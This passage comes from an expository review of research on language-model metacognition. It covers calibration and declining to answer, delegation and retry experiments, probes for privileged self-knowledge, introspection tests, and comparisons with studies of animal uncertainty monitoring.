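It is fairer to compare these decisions with a blanket policy of always declining or always answering. Declining everything would have been right for 60.5% of the Brier-trained model's answers, and using its confidence to decide raised that share by about 18 percentage points. For GPT-5, answering everything would have been right 68.0% of the time, and using confidence raised that by about 4 points.

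At t = 0, the program declines nothing, and the Brier-trained model gets 39.5% of the problems right. As t rises, refusals quickly replace errors, and at t = 1 no errors remain. At nearly every threshold, the fraction of given answers that were right was at least t, and the fraction of declined answers that would have been right was below t. The frontier models in the comparison declined too much at low thresholds and made too many errors at high ones. But GPT-5 started from a much higher accuracy, and averaged over all thresholds, it would still give about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the Brier-trained model.

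The researchers tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, without further training. The Brier reward had raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704, so some of the ability to rank answers carried over from mathematics. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the model's calibration error of 0.46 as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is still poor calibration. The small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of that size means its average confidence was probably around 50%. With t at 0.5, its decisions were right 54% of the time, compared with 94% if it had declined every question.

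### Risky answers

Servajean and Servajean studied control that does not involve declining to answer. They repeated their three two-choice tests on sentences, but some prompts described one answer as high-risk. A cautious model should then require stronger evidence before giving that answer. In signal detection theory, this means moving its criterion, the cut-off between the two answers.

The table shows how many standard deviations each model's criterion moved between prompts that made one answer risky and prompts that made the other risky.

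| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Missing "the" | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Every model moved towards the safer answer in every task, and GPT-5 moved much further than the others. If the models had changed their answers at random, d′ would have fallen, but it showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. This suggests that the models mostly changed their answers on doubtful sentences.

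This is real sensitivity to risk, but the prompts gave no numerical penalties, so we can't tell whether the shifts were the right size. It is also limited evidence of metacognition, because a model can demand stronger evidence that a "the" is missing without estimating its own reliability. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models truly monitor themselves. Still, the results suggest that the models in the penalty experiments may have ignored the stakes because they habitually answer, not because they are unable to respond to stakes.

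### Handing questions to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their confidence without asking them to state it. Each model first answered a set of questions alone. In the "Delegate Game", it then saw a teammate's record on other questions and chose whether to answer each question itself or hand it over. The goal was for the two to get as many right as possible. A model that acts on accurate confidence should mostly hand over questions it had got wrong alone.

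In Ackerman's interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, eight of 11 models gained accuracy in the game on GPQA, which requires scientific reasoning, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks factual questions. This was surprising because people seem to know at a glance whether they know a fact, but seem to find it harder to judge whether they can solve a problem.

However, the GPQA questions were multiple-choice and the SimpleQA questions were not. When Ackerman added answer options to the SimpleQA questions, several models that had failed on them succeeded. Removing the options from GPQA made the models do worse. Some failures had little to do with confidence in particular answers. GPT-4o delegated too rarely, Grok 3 delegated too often, and several models changed correct answers to wrong ones between the solo test and the game. A model that guesses again has at least a 25%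 chance of being right with four options and almost no chance without them.

The full paper covers more models and measures how strongly delegation correlated with earlier errors after controlling for clues such as a question's topic and length. The correlation was weak, at most 0.3 for any model on any question set, and did not differ significantly between reasoning and factual questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than either would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models followed misleading clues, for example by delegating factual questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those.

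Ackerman's "Second Chance Game" tests whether a model can act on knowledge of what it would say. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and has to give a different one. Many models changed their answers more often in this game than after a neutral request to answer again, but even the best changed theirs at most half as often as they should have.

### Choosing how to try again

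When a model has low confidence in its answer to a mathematical problem, it can usually do better than decline to answer, because more computation may solve the problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems from a cleaned version of Omni-MATH. The model tried each problem in four ways: in a single attempt; with repeated self-correction; as a team of copies acting as planner, executor and reviewer; and as a group of copies that deliberated until they approved an answer.

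After the single attempt, the model saw the problem and its final answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. These estimates predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.885, but were much worse at identifying problems that needed a particular kind of teamwork. On 8.8% of all problems, single attempts and self-correction failed but the planning team succeeded. If a researcher flagged the problems with the lowest confidence, about 17% of those flagged would belong to this group, averaged over different cut-offs. For problems that only group deliberation solved, the figure was about 10%, compared with 4.2% for random flagging.

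Low confidence indicates that an answer is probably wrong, but not what would correct it. Luck also limits how well a correction can be predicted, because the model tried each method only once per problem and some late successes may have been chance.

The table compares ways of choosing a method on 423 test problems.

| Policy | Solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always one attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
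| Always self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Always the planning team | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Always group deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| Self-correction only if confidence is below 70% | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Model chooses the method | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Cheapest method that worked, chosen in hindsight | 92.4% | 101,100 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence can help decide whether to go beyond a single attempt. The confidence rule, which used estimates made before the attempt, beat the model's own choice of method with fewer tokens. But it was hardly any better than always using self-correction, which ignored confidence and solved half a percentage point more for about 6% more tokens.

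### Whether the program or the model is in control

In several of these experiments, control worked best when a program outside the model decided which questions to decline. Training succeeded only after Wu, Liu and colleagues had a program apply the threshold, and a program would also have improved the scores in the penalty experiments. A critic could conclude that the model only supplies monitoring and that the surrounding program provides the control. Any model with informative confidence could then gain control from one extra line of code, and the control view would add little to the functional view.

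One reply is that models do use confidence internally, though badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice factual questions, first without and then with an option to decline. Its token probabilities in the first round predicted which questions it declined in the second much better than the questions' general difficulty did. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident from unconfident answers. Strengthening the pattern cut refusals to 7.0%, while reversing it raised them to 66.5%.

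These numbers make the intervention look more conclusive than it is, because the researchers had partly defined confidence by how unlikely the model was to decline. GPT-4o was also inefficient at choosing which questions to decline. It declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so a program that kept the same number of answers, chosen by confidence alone, would probably have got about nine in ten right.

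A model can still be in control of whether it answers when someone else sets the confidence threshold. A student taking an exam with penalties for errors also follows someone else's rule, but she judges whether she is sure enough to answer. Under the control view, a model must likewise apply the threshold to its own confidence, and most of the models in the penalty experiments failed to do so.

A threshold on the final answer also gives very limited control. It could have withheld the answer of 76 films but not corrected the two additions the model had called redundant. A more elaborate program could send the model back to a doubtful step, provided the confidence scores identified the right step. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that the critic's prediction fell when a solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that had caused it. Training the model to rate each step separately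 worked better, with an AUROC of up to 0.788 for telling correct steps from incorrect ones, compared with 0.617 before training.

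## The view that a model must know something an outsider cannot

A model can often predict from a problem alone that it will probably fail. An olympiad combinatorics problem is harder than a word problem about marbles, and a teacher or another model could see that just as well. According to the fourth view of metacognition, low confidence based on such clues is knowledge about problems. To count as self-knowledge, it must come from privileged access, meaning information about the model's own states that nobody else could get from the same problem.

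*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or what you tell them. Under the paper's strict definition, a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if its internal states contain that fact and an observer who sees only its input and output cannot reliably work it out.

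In one case, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting for randomness, but it did so without privileged access. When other researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately. Confidence in a mathematical answer might similarly come from how the problem looks.

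A stricter version of the view also requires the model to represent its own states as its own, which philosophers call second-order representation. A tired student's handwriting gets worse, so it carries information about her tiredness, but it isn't a judgement that she is tired. Similarly, a model's internal state could vary with its chance of solving a problem without representing anything like "I will probably get this wrong". A model could therefore have privileged access and still not meet the stricter requirement.

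### What a model's internal activity reveals

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged access in *Masked by Consensus* without asking models about themselves. Three open models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered questions from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA tested factual knowledge, while MATH and GSM1K tested mathematics. GSM1K has about a thousand grade-school problems in the style of GSM8K.

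The researchers recorded each model's internal activity after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. They trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether the answer would be correct. For example, one classifier predicted Qwen's success from Qwen's own activity, and another predicted it from Llama's activity on the same question. If Qwen's activity contains information about its chances of success that Llama's does not, the first classifier should do better.

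On the full question sets, the outside classifiers matched the model's own for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. But this comparison is flawed because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A classifier that detects whether Llama will succeed is therefore usually right about Qwen too, so any private information Qwen may have makes little difference to the score.

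Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For MATH, this left between 2,519 and 2,967 problems for each pair of models. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activity than with the best outside source. These results come from a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
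|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

A classifier that used the model's own activity had a small advantage over an outside classifier on facts and none on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues report the factual advantage as about 5% of the gap between the outside classifier's AUROC and a perfect 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain was 0.034, or 6.8% of that gap. This implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the outside classifier and 0.53 for the one that used Gemma's own activity, so both were close to chance on these questions.

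The test is also biased towards finding an advantage. If Llama's activity contains private information about whether Llama will succeed, that information helps to predict Qwen's success during training, because the two models usually agree, but it favours the wrong prediction on questions where they disagree. This handicap may account for some of the advantage on factual questions, although it could arise only if Llama's activity held information specific to Llama. In mathematics, a model's own activity gave no advantage despite this bias. The outside classifiers were usually better on GSM1K, but each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems, so the MATH results are stronger evidence.

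One explanation is that factual knowledge varies more between models. Whether a model remembers the winner of a minor cycling race depends on its training text, and the question gives little sign of what that text contained. Much of a mathematical problem's difficulty is visible in its wording. When the researchers stripped each MATH problem down to its nouns and names, classifiers kept about 76% of their above-chance performance, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" and "asymptote" reveal the topic. On GSM1K, the same change reduced the classifiers to chance, since "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps a problem needs.

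Other work also suggests that different models encode similar information about difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained classifiers to estimate difficulty from the internal activity of four reasoning models, and any two models' estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.926. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation. Shifting one model's activity toward greater or lesser difficulty didn't change the length of its reasoning, so the model may not use this information to decide how long to work. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a model trained on the records of many models predicted correctness better than models trained only to predict their own.

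*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. On problems from American mathematics competitions, the internal activity of GPT-OSS carried different signals for how hard students find a problem and for the model's own chance of success. The two signals diverged further as the model reasoned for longer, but the one for its own success also became harder to read. So models can have information about their own chances beyond how hard a problem is for humans. An outsider might have that information too, because another model could find the same problems easy that students find hard.

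### Whether the more confident model does better

A model's private information might instead appear in its answers to questions about its abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for such information in 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Claude. Their six benchmarks covered factual and general knowledge, legal contracts, scientific programming and mathematics. The mathematical problems were 500 from MATH (which they call MathBench) and 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Before attempting each one, a model answered yes or no when asked whether it could solve the problem without seeing any solution steps.

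The main test compares two models at a time. Suppose A predicts that it will solve a problem and B predicts that it will not. If the predictions reflect self-knowledge, A should tend to succeed where B fails. If they reflect only the problem's difficulty, and A has a lower threshold for predicting success, then their disagreement doesn't indicate which model will do better.

A little algebra shows why this isolates self-knowledge. Let c be a model's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p its result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The covariance between the two models' difference in confidence and their difference in results is

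cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B) − cov(c_A, p_B) − cov(c_B, p_A)

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's. If each model's confidence predicts the other's results just as well as its own, the terms cancel and the total is zero.

Moran and Whiting use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, instead of the covariance. Suppose two models differ in both confidence and results on 20 problems, and each model is more confident than the other on ten. If the more confident model succeeds on seven of each ten, τ is 0.4. Real benchmarks also contain many problems on which the models agree, and these tend to bring τ closer to zero, so even good self-knowledge might produce a modest value.

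The average values were very small (0.037 on the factual questions in SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH) but larger than chance would produce. The researchers then shuffled the problems for each model separately, keeping each yes or no paired with that model's own result. This removes the last two terms of the formula and leaves the first two. On every benchmark except MATH, τ was clearly higher after shuffling, so most of what made a model's confidence accurate about itself also made it accurate about other models.

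Even the small remaining signal could have come from differences in overall ability. A strong model that answers yes to everything will seem well informed compared with a weak model that answers no to everything, even though neither has judged any individual problem. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The exception arose because the prompt asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, and many reasoning models used the explanation to solve the problem. For instance, a model asked about the AIME problem on number bases might find the bases 21 and 49, add them, and only then answer yes. Moran and Whiting call this inline solving. They detected it with a program that looked for five signs: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute" or "simplify", numbered steps, and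 more than 120 words. A response with at least three signs counted as an attempt to solve the problem.

The signal on MATH appeared only when one model in the pair had been trained to reason and the other hadn't. The median τ for these mixed pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both or neither had been trained to reason showed no statistically significant signal. Moran and Whiting conclude that the reasoning models were reporting the outcome of an attempt, and don't count this as self-knowledge, though others might.

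Of the two kinds of matching pair, those without reasoning training are better evidence. These models had little inline solving to help them, and their yes or no answers gave no significant indication of which model would do better. If two reasoning models both solve problems inline but fail on different ones, their confidence should still indicate which of them will succeed. That signal may have disappeared because both models got most of MATH right and so rarely differed.

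Moran and Whiting also examined individual models more closely, choosing GPT-4o for MATH. They asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times per problem, with some randomness, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the consensus, the share of all the models that answered yes when asked once. They also trained a simple classifier on features of the text, such as its length and how many times words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" appeared. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for whether GPT-4o would solve the problem.

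| Predictor of GPT-4o's success on MATH | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own judgement | 0.630 |
| Consensus of the models | 0.742 |
| Classifier using the problem | 0.634 |
| Classifier using the problem and GPT-4o's explanation of its confidence | 0.703 |
| Classifier using the problem and GPT-4o's later solution | 0.756 |

GPT-4o predicted its own success no better than a crude count of the problem's features did, and less well than the consensus of other models. But the consensus had some advantages, because averaging over different models cancels errors that GPT-4o would repeat all 20 times, and some of those models had worked the problem out before answering. The classifier that used GPT-4o's explanation is a fairer comparison, because GPT-4o wrote the explanation before giving its yes-or-no answer. The explanation evidently contained signs of trouble that the answer didn't reflect.

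Even the models' shared sense of difficulty was a poor guide on the problems where it mattered most. Across all the MATH problems, the models' shared confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with their shared success. The correlation fell to zero when Moran and Whiting removed the problems that nearly all the models solved or failed, and those on which nearly all gave the same yes or no. On Omni-MATH, the same removals lowered it from 0.43 to about 0.08.

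### Outsiders that resemble the model

Whether a model has privileged access depends partly on which outsider it is compared with. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models that had learned to predict the same behaviour, and Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access.

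But a model also resembles itself more than it resembles anything else. An identical twin could probably predict your choices better than a stranger could, without access to your thoughts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used to start training. For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, they recorded which sentence each model assigned the higher probability and, separately, which one it chose when asked about grammar.

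A model's choices matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, though they should have if models can look up their own knowledge of language. The more similar two models were, the better one's choices matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further. By this standard, an advantage over an unrelated model is weak evidence of privileged access. Ashuach and colleagues compared models from different families, so some of the factual advantage they found might disappear in a comparison with a nearly identical model.

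Results for explanations of behaviour are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Similarity between the explainer and the model being explained might account for this too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from the same data to predict their own behaviour and the other's, and the outsider predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

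Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. But he says such results don't show that a model is aware of its own processing. A model might begin to work out its answer and report what it finds, much as you could predict your answer to 7 × 8 by multiplying.

### Access without self-monitoring

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) generalize this point. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so a report that depends on them is little evidence of introspection. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. Privileged access is therefore necessary but not sufficient for introspection in their sense.

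A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers inside the model get too large. Its reports could be very accurate, and someone who saw only the prompt could not produce them. Yet the rule would work like a smoke alarm, since nothing in it represents the model's state as a state of the model. A mathematical counterpart would be a mechanism that lowers a model's stated confidence whenever several next words are almost equally probable. It would use information from inside the model and might track errors well, but it need not involve judging that a line of reasoning is shaky.

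Accuracy alone can't distinguish such a mechanism from real self-monitoring, so Singh and colleagues look for cases where the two would behave differently. Their main example is an experiment in which Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds. On some trials he added a pattern representing a particular concept to a model's internal activity, and on others he added nothing. The models sometimes detected the added pattern and rarely reported one when there was none.

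An injected thought also makes a model's internal state unusual, and the models might have detected only that. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They left the internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi or democracy, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that detects interference with its internal activity should not report an injection on these trials.

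Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial, but they often classified the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also came close to Lindsey's results with two options but failed with three. The researchers could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used because they could not alter those models' internal activity.

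Singh and colleagues leave open whether models can introspect. Passing the test would not have proved that they can, since injections may leave a distinctive trace that a simple detector could learn. They suggest looking for internal features that respond to many kinds of trouble, that the model uses when it hedges or changes course, and that can be distinguished from the cue that triggers them. In mathematics, this might be a feature that responds to both sign errors and false lemmas, leads the model to recheck its work, and stays inactive when a long problem is going well. The confidence pattern in Gemma 3 27B partly meets the second condition, because it changed how often the model declined questions, but that alone doesn't show that the pattern represents the model's own state.

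Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can deliberately change their internal states. A model wrote the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. The score was based on its internal activity, for example on how positive that activity was, but the model wasn't told this. Since the words were fixed, the model could raise its score only by changing the activity. In one typical set of results, the activity became more positive over the session even when the researchers rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Some models showed real effects in some settings, but these were small and inconsistent.

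### The dispute over uncertain animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued over the same two demands for decades. In a typical experiment, an animal faces easy and hard trials and can decline any of them. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a series of images and had to remember the order of two of them. The task was easier when more images came between the two. The monkeys declined hard trials more often than easy ones, and were more accurate on trials they chose to take than on trials they were forced to take.

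J. David Smith and other researchers interpret this kind of behaviour as uncertainty monitoring. But the experimenter could have predicted many of the refusals from the number of images in between, just as an outsider can predict many of a model's failures from the difficulty of the problems. Past rewards and penalties might also have taught an animal to avoid certain trials. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews attempts to rule this out. Researchers have moved animals to new tasks and delayed the feedback. Robert Hampton and others have also had monkeys choose, before a memory test appeared, whether to take it, so that nothing in the test could prompt a refusal.

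These controls may exclude simple learned habits, but the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Monitoring without metacognition* (2004) that Smith and colleagues had overlooked an explanation between habit and metacognition. An animal can think about the world, and respond sensibly to weak evidence, without thinking about its own thoughts. Carruthers and Williams, in *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), explain the refusals as estimates of risk. A monkey may decline because each answer seems likely to lose it a reward, much as it might avoid a thin branch. Servajean and Servajean's models, which moved towards the safer answer when a prompt made the other one risky, could also be estimating risk.

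Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. They also report that the psychologist Josef Perner thinks the biggest challenge for behavioural tests is to distinguish being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey can be uncertain, and act accordingly, without being aware of its uncertainty. Some of the best evidence comes from monkeys with an impaired region at the front of the brain, which behaved as though they didn't know things they did know. This suggests that judging whether one remembers something depends on a process separate from the memory itself. Singh and colleagues want the same kind of separation in language models, and point out that researchers can observe everything that happens inside a model.

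Other researchers think the stricter requirement is too strong. Proust (2019) connects it with the Greek prefix "meta", which suggests thoughts about thoughts, and notes that knowing what one knows in this sense requires concepts of knowledge and of mental states. Many psychologists also recognise a simpler, procedural metacognition that works through feelings of confidence or doubt. This kind doesn't require thoughts about thoughts, but according to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, researchers regard privileged access, in the form of private, internally generated cues, as necessary for both kinds.

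### Small models, yes-or-no answers and inferred self-knowledge

The evidence against privileged access in mathematics has limits. The main models that Ashuach and colleagues tested had only seven to nine billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but current frontier models are much more capable and reason at much greater length. The simple classifiers may also have missed information encoded in a more complicated form.

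A more serious limit is that the classifiers used only a model's activity from before it started to write. Private information about a mathematical answer might arise later, when the model chooses a method or makes a slip. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined internal activity early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. After controlling for question difficulty, this activity added little to predictions across different questions, but it still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which nobody could do from the question alone. But an outsider who read the partial solutions might be able to do it, so this is not yet privileged access in the strict sense.

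Moran and Whiting's pairwise test has a different weakness because it measured confidence with a single yes or no. It would miss the difference between a model that was 95% sure and one that was 55% sure, since both would answer yes. Most of the models were also overconfident on MATH, which leaves fewer problems on which their yes-or-no answers differ. A model trained to match its confidence to the agreement among its own repeated answers might do better, since that agreement is a fact about the particular model. Asking GPT-4o 20 times gave a finer measure but an AUROC of only 0.630, though this was one older model.

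A more basic objection is that people often know themselves from evidence anyone could have. A student, for example, can learn from her exam results that she is bad at geometry. Hampton (2019) notes that people use both direct and indirect information to judge their own cognition. Subias and colleagues therefore question whether researchers should automatically rule out metacognition in animals that use external cues. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a philosophical tradition in which people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use for other people's, but set it aside because it is a weaker notion of introspection than the one they test.

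If inference is enough for self-knowledge, a model that has learned from its record that it often makes mistakes in long multiplications has some. Privileged access would then be one source of metacognition among several. But models don't seem to be especially good at this kind of inference either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave on various tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did when they were given only an abstract description of the behaviour, and 0.19 when they also saw a record of their past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the other models' behaviour with a correlation of 0.28.

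## Whether confidence before solving differs from confidence after

A model can use its past record to judge whether it can solve a problem, or it can attempt the problem and look at the result. Similarly, a person who wonders whether she can touch her toes can rely on memory or bend down and try. The four views of metacognition first disagree about whether knowledge gained by trying counts as self-knowledge.

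A model states prospective confidence before solving a problem, so it can use only the question and any information it has about itself. Retrospective confidence can also use the attempt. Finlay and colleagues write prospective confidence as P(correct | problem) and retrospective confidence as P(correct | problem, reasoning, answer). In the AIME problem on number bases, a model might state high confidence beforehand because the numbers are small. After answering 70, it can also check that the bases 21 and 49 give 28 and 56, which both divide 56.

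Seeing the attempt can improve an ideal forecaster's expected Brier score and cannot worsen it. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. The best confidence before solving is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Suppose also that half of the attempts look sound and have a 90% chance of being right, while the rest look shaky and have a 10% chance. Reporting confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 after solving would lower the expected score to 0.09. Real models may misjudge their attempts, so they could improve less or even score worse than before solving.

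### Asking a model not to solve

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) used three prompts. The first shows the problem, forbids solving it, and tells the model to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways it might fail, then output only a percentage. The second tells the model to solve the problem. The third reminds the model that it has already answered and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. A later study, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), used similar prompts but added an instruction to the third not to solve the problem again. The prompt in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tells the model to guess how likely it is to be right but does not ask for an answer.

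A model may ignore any of these instructions. Moran and Whiting detected inline solving in models that were asked only whether they could solve a problem. Their detector works only on visible text, and some commercial models hide their reasoning. Limiting the length of the response helps. In the July study, Kale allowed the open models 32 tokens to state a confidence, which is too few to write out a competition solution but enough for a short sum. A model may also do some of the work internally before it writes anything. A stricter check would be to request the answer under the same limit and discard every problem the model gets right.

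### What an attempt adds

The table shows Kale's results for mathematics. The figures for the open models are averages over five models with up to 32 billion parameters.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Open models | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

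Claude's confidence before solving was no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, but its confidence afterwards was fairly good. Claude's Brier score improved from 0.231 to 0.140, while GPT-5.4's improved only from 0.366 to 0.330.

Kale concludes in the July paper that solving improves confidence most in mathematics. This is true of AUROC for the two closed models, but nearly all of the gain is Claude's. For the open models, the average gain in AUROC was about 0.03 in mathematics and 0.05 on factual questions. The October study does not provide independent support, because the two papers probably report the same runs. Their mathematical results for the closed models match to two decimals, although the July paper lists GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH as its sources and the October paper lists 500 problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange.

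The October paper also mentions a limit of 450 tokens on each response. Many solutions to hard problems are longer than that. If the limit cut some of Claude's solutions short, Claude could have recognised those failures afterwards from the missing answer alone. Part of its large gain might therefore have little to do with judging mathematics.

Attempting a problem can also make a model's confidence less reliable. On logic puzzles in the October study, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.767 before answering to 0.695 afterwards, and its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from both models, average confidence on those that relied on invented facts or misused theorems was 0.84 before answering and still 0.76 afterwards.

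Kale repeated the October tests in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the mathematical problems changed the ECE by at most 0.03, so the difference between the two kinds of confidence does not seem to depend on English. Calibration was much worse on new questions about local events reported in the Marathi press. GPT-5.4's ECE before answering was 0.421 on these, compared with 0.195 on English trivia. This suggests that missing knowledge harms calibration more than a change of language does, though the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways.

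The July paper's main experiment tested how much of the information present after solving is already available before it. Kale trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct, using an open model's internal activity after solving. A second predictor then learned to reproduce the classifier's estimates from activity recorded before solving. In mathematics, the average AUROC was 0.634 for a classifier trained directly on the earlier activity, 0.652 for the second predictor and 0.668 for the classifier that used the later activity. Kale reports that the second predictor recovered 32% of the gap between the two classifiers, the lowest share of the three domains, though these averages imply about half. The second predictor used only activity from before the attempt, so the attempt itself added even less information than the small gap suggests.

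### Training a model to give both

Finlay and colleagues used a method they call CALIBER to train models to state a confidence, reason, answer, and then state a second confidence. During training, the model attempted each problem 32 times. The target for the first confidence was the share of attempts that succeeded, and the target for the second was 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If 24 attempts succeeded, the first target was 0.75 for all 32, while the second was 1 for those 24 and 0 for the other eight. The reward for each confidence fell with the square of its distance from the target.

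The next table shows the average confidence of the two trained models on 1,000 new mathematical problems.

| Model | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Right | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| | Wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| 30 billion parameters | Right | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| | Wrong | 0.912 | 0.646 |

Before solving, the larger model's average confidence was only 2 percentage points higher on problems it went on to get right than on those it got wrong, but after solving the gap was 22 points. Solving also removed most of its overconfidence, as its average confidence fell from about 93% to 83%, and it got about 82% of the problems right.

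Attempting a problem can reveal an error that the model could not have predicted from the question. In one problem given to the smaller model, a person with flu starts an outbreak, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have had it. The model had to find how many people each person infects per round, as a whole number. Its confidence before solving was 0.80. It wrote 1 + x + x² = 196, which leaves out the people the first person infects in the second round. The correct equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13. The model's equation gives about 13.5. The model noticed that this was not a whole number, but it answered 14 anyway and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

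Some of the gain from solving evidently also comes from the model getting a better sense of how hard the problem is. Finlay and colleagues trained two other versions of the smaller model to give a single confidence, one before reasoning and one after answering. The target for both was the share of attempts at a problem that succeeded, so training did not reward either version for distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. Their accuracy was almost equal, but the AUROC was 0.681 when confidence came before reasoning and 0.793 when it came after answering.

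The larger model's first confidence may be poor partly because of how it was trained. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded everything at once, the first confidence got stuck on a few values because its reward varied too little between attempts to have much influence. They therefore began by training the first confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model but only 100 in the larger one.

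### Longer reasoning

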